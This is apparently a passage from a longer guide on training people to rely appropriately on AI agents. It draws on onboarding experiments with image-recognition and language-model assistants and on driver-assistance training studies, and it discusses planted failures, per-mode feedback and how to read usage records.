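Asking operators to predict what an AI will do can reveal a misunderstanding before it affects real work. In the aircraft game, participants took a quiz on the agent's behaviour only after the last round. Before the first round, a trainer could ask the same questions, such as whether the agent will fly to a near target or a distant cluster, and then explain the rule behind each answer.

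Mozannar, Lee and colleagues built lessons of this kind in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with help from an image-recognition program. The program is now old, but the teaching method doesn't depend on it.

To decide what to teach, the researchers first recorded how 25 people judged the photographs alone and with the AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar photographs in which people often made the wrong choice between using the AI's answer and ignoring it. For each group, it calculated how much a simple rule would help:

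gain = errors with people's usual choices − errors with the rule.

The rule for each group of photographs could be to use the AI or to ignore it, so the lessons could correct too little reliance as well as too much. A language model then described each group and revised the description when the algorithm found photographs that didn't fit. For example, its first description of one group mentioned highways at night but not that the roads were clear of traffic.

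In each lesson, participants judged a photograph with the AI's answer in view and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the group the photograph came from, along with how accurate people and the AI were in that group and whether to use the AI there. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

About 50 people took part in each version of the experiment. Everyone who worked with the AI first read a card, similar to a model card, that gave the accuracy of people and of the AI.

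| | Correct answers | How often people chose "Use AI Answer" |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | – |
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| With the AI, after the card only | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| After the card and full lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| After the card and lessons without rules | 80.4% | 24.4% |
| After the card, with recommendations during the task | 81.4% | 21.4% |

People who took the full lessons were significantly more accurate than those who had only read the card (p = .042, after a correction for multiple tests). They also chose the AI's answer more often, though this increase is about two standard errors and so less certain than the gain in accuracy. Although the lessons covered the AI's weaknesses, they seem to have led people to use it more.

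The experiment does not show which part of the lessons helped. People who made predictions and received feedback but did not learn any rules scored only 2.2 points lower than those who took the full lessons, a gap of little more than one standard error. A different algorithm had also chosen the groups their examples came from, so the missing rules were not the only difference.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers gives a reason to state the rule. They asked participants to work out for themselves where an AI did well or badly, and only half described the groups accurately. The participants who described them accurately performed significantly better, although they may have been more able or attentive to begin with.

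Lessons don't always help. In a second task, participants answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. They got 75.0% right after reading only the card and 74.4% after both the card and the lessons. People working alone got 52.8% right, and the AI alone got 72.9%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons added little because the AI was so much better than the participants and its explanations often showed when it was unsure.

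### Feedback on what drivers know

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) describes two experiments for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, that tested whether better training also leads to better decisions. The first compared three kinds of training, with 20 people in each group. All participants watched a video on how to use adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, and a highway system that combines cruise control with continuous steering. The video also explained where the systems may not work.

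One group saw only this video. A second group also learned about driver-related issues, such as trusting the systems too much and losing track of the traffic. A third group received feedback on a knowledge test before watching the video. The computer marked each answer and gave the correct one, and an experimenter then discussed the mistakes with them.

| | Video only | Video and driver issues | Video and feedback |
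|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in knowledge of cruise control (percentage points) | 11.9 | 10.8 | 29.2 |
| Gain in knowledge of lane keeping | 5.7 | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| Gain in knowledge of the highway system | 15.0 | 11.7 | 15.8 |
| Trust score after the drive | 59.7 | 59.6 | 56.6 |
| Satisfaction with the systems (−2 to +2) | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The feedback group learned significantly more than the others overall, mainly because of its large gain on cruise control. But the tests before and after training had the same questions, and this group had already seen the correct answers, so some of the gain may come from remembering them. The group also had more room to improve on cruise control, since it started at 62% correct, compared with 70% and 75% for the others.

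Participants then drove through nine short scenarios in a simulator. They had to switch a system off when they thought it had reached its limits and leave it on otherwise. All three groups made the right decision 68% to 72% of the time. The kind of training did not significantly affect accuracy, reaction time or trust. The groups that received extra training were less satisfied with the systems than the group that saw only the video.

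Drivers were sometimes too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough, which doesn't suggest a general leaning towards caution. Only 43% switched cruise control off in a dark tunnel, as they had learned to do, while 42% failed to leave the combined system on for a moderate highway curve that it could handle. The drivers may have needed more help recognising limits than encouragement to use or avoid the systems.

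Drivers may also have learned in the simulator to ignore what they had been taught about the systems' limits. Zhang and colleagues programmed the systems to work properly even in conditions described as beyond those limits, so that malfunctions would not influence drivers' decisions. A driver who left cruise control on in the tunnel therefore saw no malfunction. A few participants said afterwards that they had sometimes left a system on because they saw nothing go wrong. The researchers counted this as an error, but it would be reasonable given what the drivers had seen.

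The feedback was also about questionnaire answers, but an overcautious operator needs to learn which takeovers were unnecessary. The phishing experiments came closer to this by giving participants feedback on their decisions.

### Practice in a real car

The second experiment had 60 new participants in four groups of 15. Two groups trained by video. One only watched, while the other had to answer questions about driving scenes. The other two groups trained in a car on a one-mile test track. In one, the experimenter drove and demonstrated the systems. In the other, participants drove themselves, completing one lap with each system. On every lap, they came to roadworks and a sharp curve, both beyond the systems' limits.

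People who trained in the car gained more knowledge than those who trained by video (p = .027). But neither the car nor the hands-on practice led to significantly better decisions in the simulator. The percentages of correct decisions in the table come from adding up the researchers' counts for each scenario.

| | Video, watching | Video, answering questions | Car, watching | Car, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
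| Correct decisions | 71% | 70% | 67% | 68% |
| Average reaction to a limit of cruise control | 8.2 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 5.6 seconds | 10.0 seconds |
| Trust score | 58.5 | 66.0 | 61.8 | 52.1 |

Participants who had driven the car trusted the systems less than those who had watched the experimenter drive (p = .032). They also reacted more slowly to the limits of cruise control, but rated the systems as more useful. So even practice that increases people's knowledge of a system can lower their trust in it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a short drive with unfamiliar technology in an unfamiliar car may have made participants uncertain.

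The design of the laps may have contributed. Each participant used a system for a single lap and had to take over twice, which is a poor basis for judging ordinary driving. But this can't be the whole explanation, because those who watched saw the same two limits and trusted the systems more. People may give more weight to a takeover they have to perform themselves.

The experiment can't show whether practice reduced excess caution, because all nine scenarios required drivers to respond to a limit. A driver who switched off every system at the first opportunity would have got a perfect score, so training that made people too cautious would have looked successful.

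Too little caution had serious consequences in some scenarios. There were 28 collisions in 540 trials, 12 of them on a sharp curve with cruise control on. In most of those 12, drivers seem not to have seen the curve coming or not to have realised that cruise control would not slow the car for it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training in the car may have helped in situations like those on the track, but their counts give little support for this. On the sharp curve with cruise control, 18 of the 30 people trained in the car decided correctly, compared with 19 of the 30 trained by video. At the roadworks, 18 of the car group and 17 of the video group did. The one large difference was on a sharp curve with combined steering and speed control, where 29 of the car group and 23 of the video group decided correctly. An exact test of that difference gives a p-value of about .05, which is weak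 evidence when there are nine scenarios to compare.

Drivers' decisions depended much more on how easy a limit was to notice. In heavy traffic, 90% responded correctly, but only 17% did when a vehicle ahead hid the lane markings. A trainer who wants drivers to act on a warning should therefore have them practice spotting the warning signs, especially those that are easy to miss.

### Trying every mode, including the ones to avoid

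Operators who explore freely may not try every mode. Many people in the aircraft game's practice group chose to experiment with Auto, but a wary operator could easily spend a whole practice round in familiar modes. A trainer can prevent this by requiring a set number of trials in each mode before allowing free exploration.

Requiring more trials can make practice more likely to correct the caution. After ten required trials in the earlier example, the drone pilot had a 74% chance of deciding to use a mode that succeeds 90% of the time. With 20 trials, she needs at least 16 successes, and the chance rises to about 96%.

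This kind of practice wouldn't lead her to use a bad mode, because if the true success rate were 50%, she would have less than a 1% chance of seeing 16 successes in 20 trials.

However, twenty trials in each of several modes take time, and practice may be tiring. The practice group in the aircraft game reported more effort and frustration than the others. But in the driving experiment, the groups that had practised, by video or in the car, reported a lower average workload after the simulator drive than the groups that had only watched, although the difference was not significant (p = .12).

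Practice can also make operators too confident, since a rare failure may never appear in a short session. The pilot might then start work believing she no longer needs to watch the agent.

### Planting failures without teaching a false rate

Trainers can plant failures so that every operator sees some, but operators may then conclude that the agent fails as often at work as it did in training. Suppose the pilot sees 18 successes in 20 trials. If she still counts the document as six successes in ten, her estimate rises to 24/30, or 80%. If the trainer adds five planted failures and she counts them like any others, her estimate falls to 24/35, or 69%. That is just below the 70% she requires, so she would avoid a mode that succeeds 90% of the time.

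Adding enough successes to restore the true failure rate is seldom practical. For an agent that fails in 2% of uses, the trainer would have to include 49 successes for each planted failure. The trainer can instead keep the planted failures in a separate exercise and tell operators that failures are more common there than in normal work. The trainer should not reveal which cases will go wrong, because operators also need to practise noticing failures.

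It also helps to keep the failure rate realistic within each condition. For the inspection agent in the rewritten warning, a trainer could arrange ten inspections in each condition, with three failures in dense fog and none elsewhere:

| | Share of real inspections | Failures in the exercise | Failure rate at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 5% | 3 in 10 | 30% |
| Mist | 10% | 0 in 10 | 3% |
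| Clear weather | 85% | 0 in 10 | 1% |
| All conditions | 100% | 3 in 30 (10%) | 2.65% |

The exercise portrays dense fog accurately but includes it far more often than pilots meet it at work, so the agent fails almost four times as often in the exercise. The trainer can correct the impression this gives by telling pilots that only one real inspection in 20 takes place in dense fog.

The exercise also makes mist and clear weather look perfectly safe, because ten inspections are too few to reflect such small failure rates, so pilots still need the written figures for those conditions. A trainer could add a labelled demonstration of a failure in clear weather to show what one looks like, without counting it in the results.

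The seven successful inspections in dense fog matter as much as the three failures. If the agent failed every time there was fog, pilots would learn to take over at the first sign of it. With both successes and failures, they can look for differences between the cases the agent handles and those it doesn't.

The order of trials may matter too. In computer simulations by Lebiere and colleagues, early failures reduced reliance more than later ones, which suggests planting failures only after the ordinary trials.

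The trainer should also explain each failure afterwards, so that operators don't come to distrust the agent in every situation. But an explanation can also lead to too much reliance, as the camouflaged-soldier experiment showed, so the trainer should make clear when the same failure could happen again.

### Reviewing the results of each mode

Operators can learn little from an overall score about where they were too cautious. A review should give the results for each mode and condition separately, and count unnecessary takeovers as well as missed failures. If a pilot took over in eight of ten misty inspections, she needs to know in how many of those eight the agent would have failed. The trainer can find out by letting the simulated agent finish each inspection after the pilot takes over.

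Such feedback would address a bias that experience at work often doesn't correct. A pilot who fails to step in usually finds out, because something goes wrong. But if she takes over unnecessarily, she sees only that the inspection went well, and may believe she prevented a failure.

The review should also compare the agent's results with those of pilots. A few practice inspections can't measure small failure rates, so the comparison should use results from many pilots and flights.

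### What experience at work can show

Once people start using an agent for real work, usage records can show whether they give it more freedom over time. Some AI agents ask for approval before each action unless the user lets them act alone, and users can interrupt them at any point. If experienced users individually approve fewer actions than beginners do, experience may have made them less cautious.

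The difference could arise without anyone becoming less cautious, because people choose whether to keep using an agent. In an invented example, 100 people start using one, and each has the same number of sessions. The agent suits the work of 60 of them, who let it act alone in 40% of their sessions. The other 40 let it act alone in 10% of theirs, so the average for beginners is 28%. If those 40 then stop using it, the average among the remaining users is 40%.

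The people who stop using an agent may be the ones who most need help overcoming their caution. Someone who reads about an agent's limits, tries it once and never returns won't appear in any figures about experienced users. To find out whether experience reduces caution, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session and include those who stop.

Users may also change which tasks they give the agent. Someone who learns which tasks an agent does well will give it more of them and can reasonably supervise that work less closely. Their reliance has improved, but anyone comparing their behavior over time without accounting for the change in tasks would wrongly conclude that they trust the agent more in general.

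Interruptions are even harder to interpret. A beginner who approves each action before it runs has little reason to interrupt, because they can simply refuse a bad one. An experienced user who lets the agent act alone has to interrupt to stop it, so they may interrupt more often even though they give the agent more freedom. Without knowing which interruptions were necessary, researchers can't tell whether either user is too cautious.
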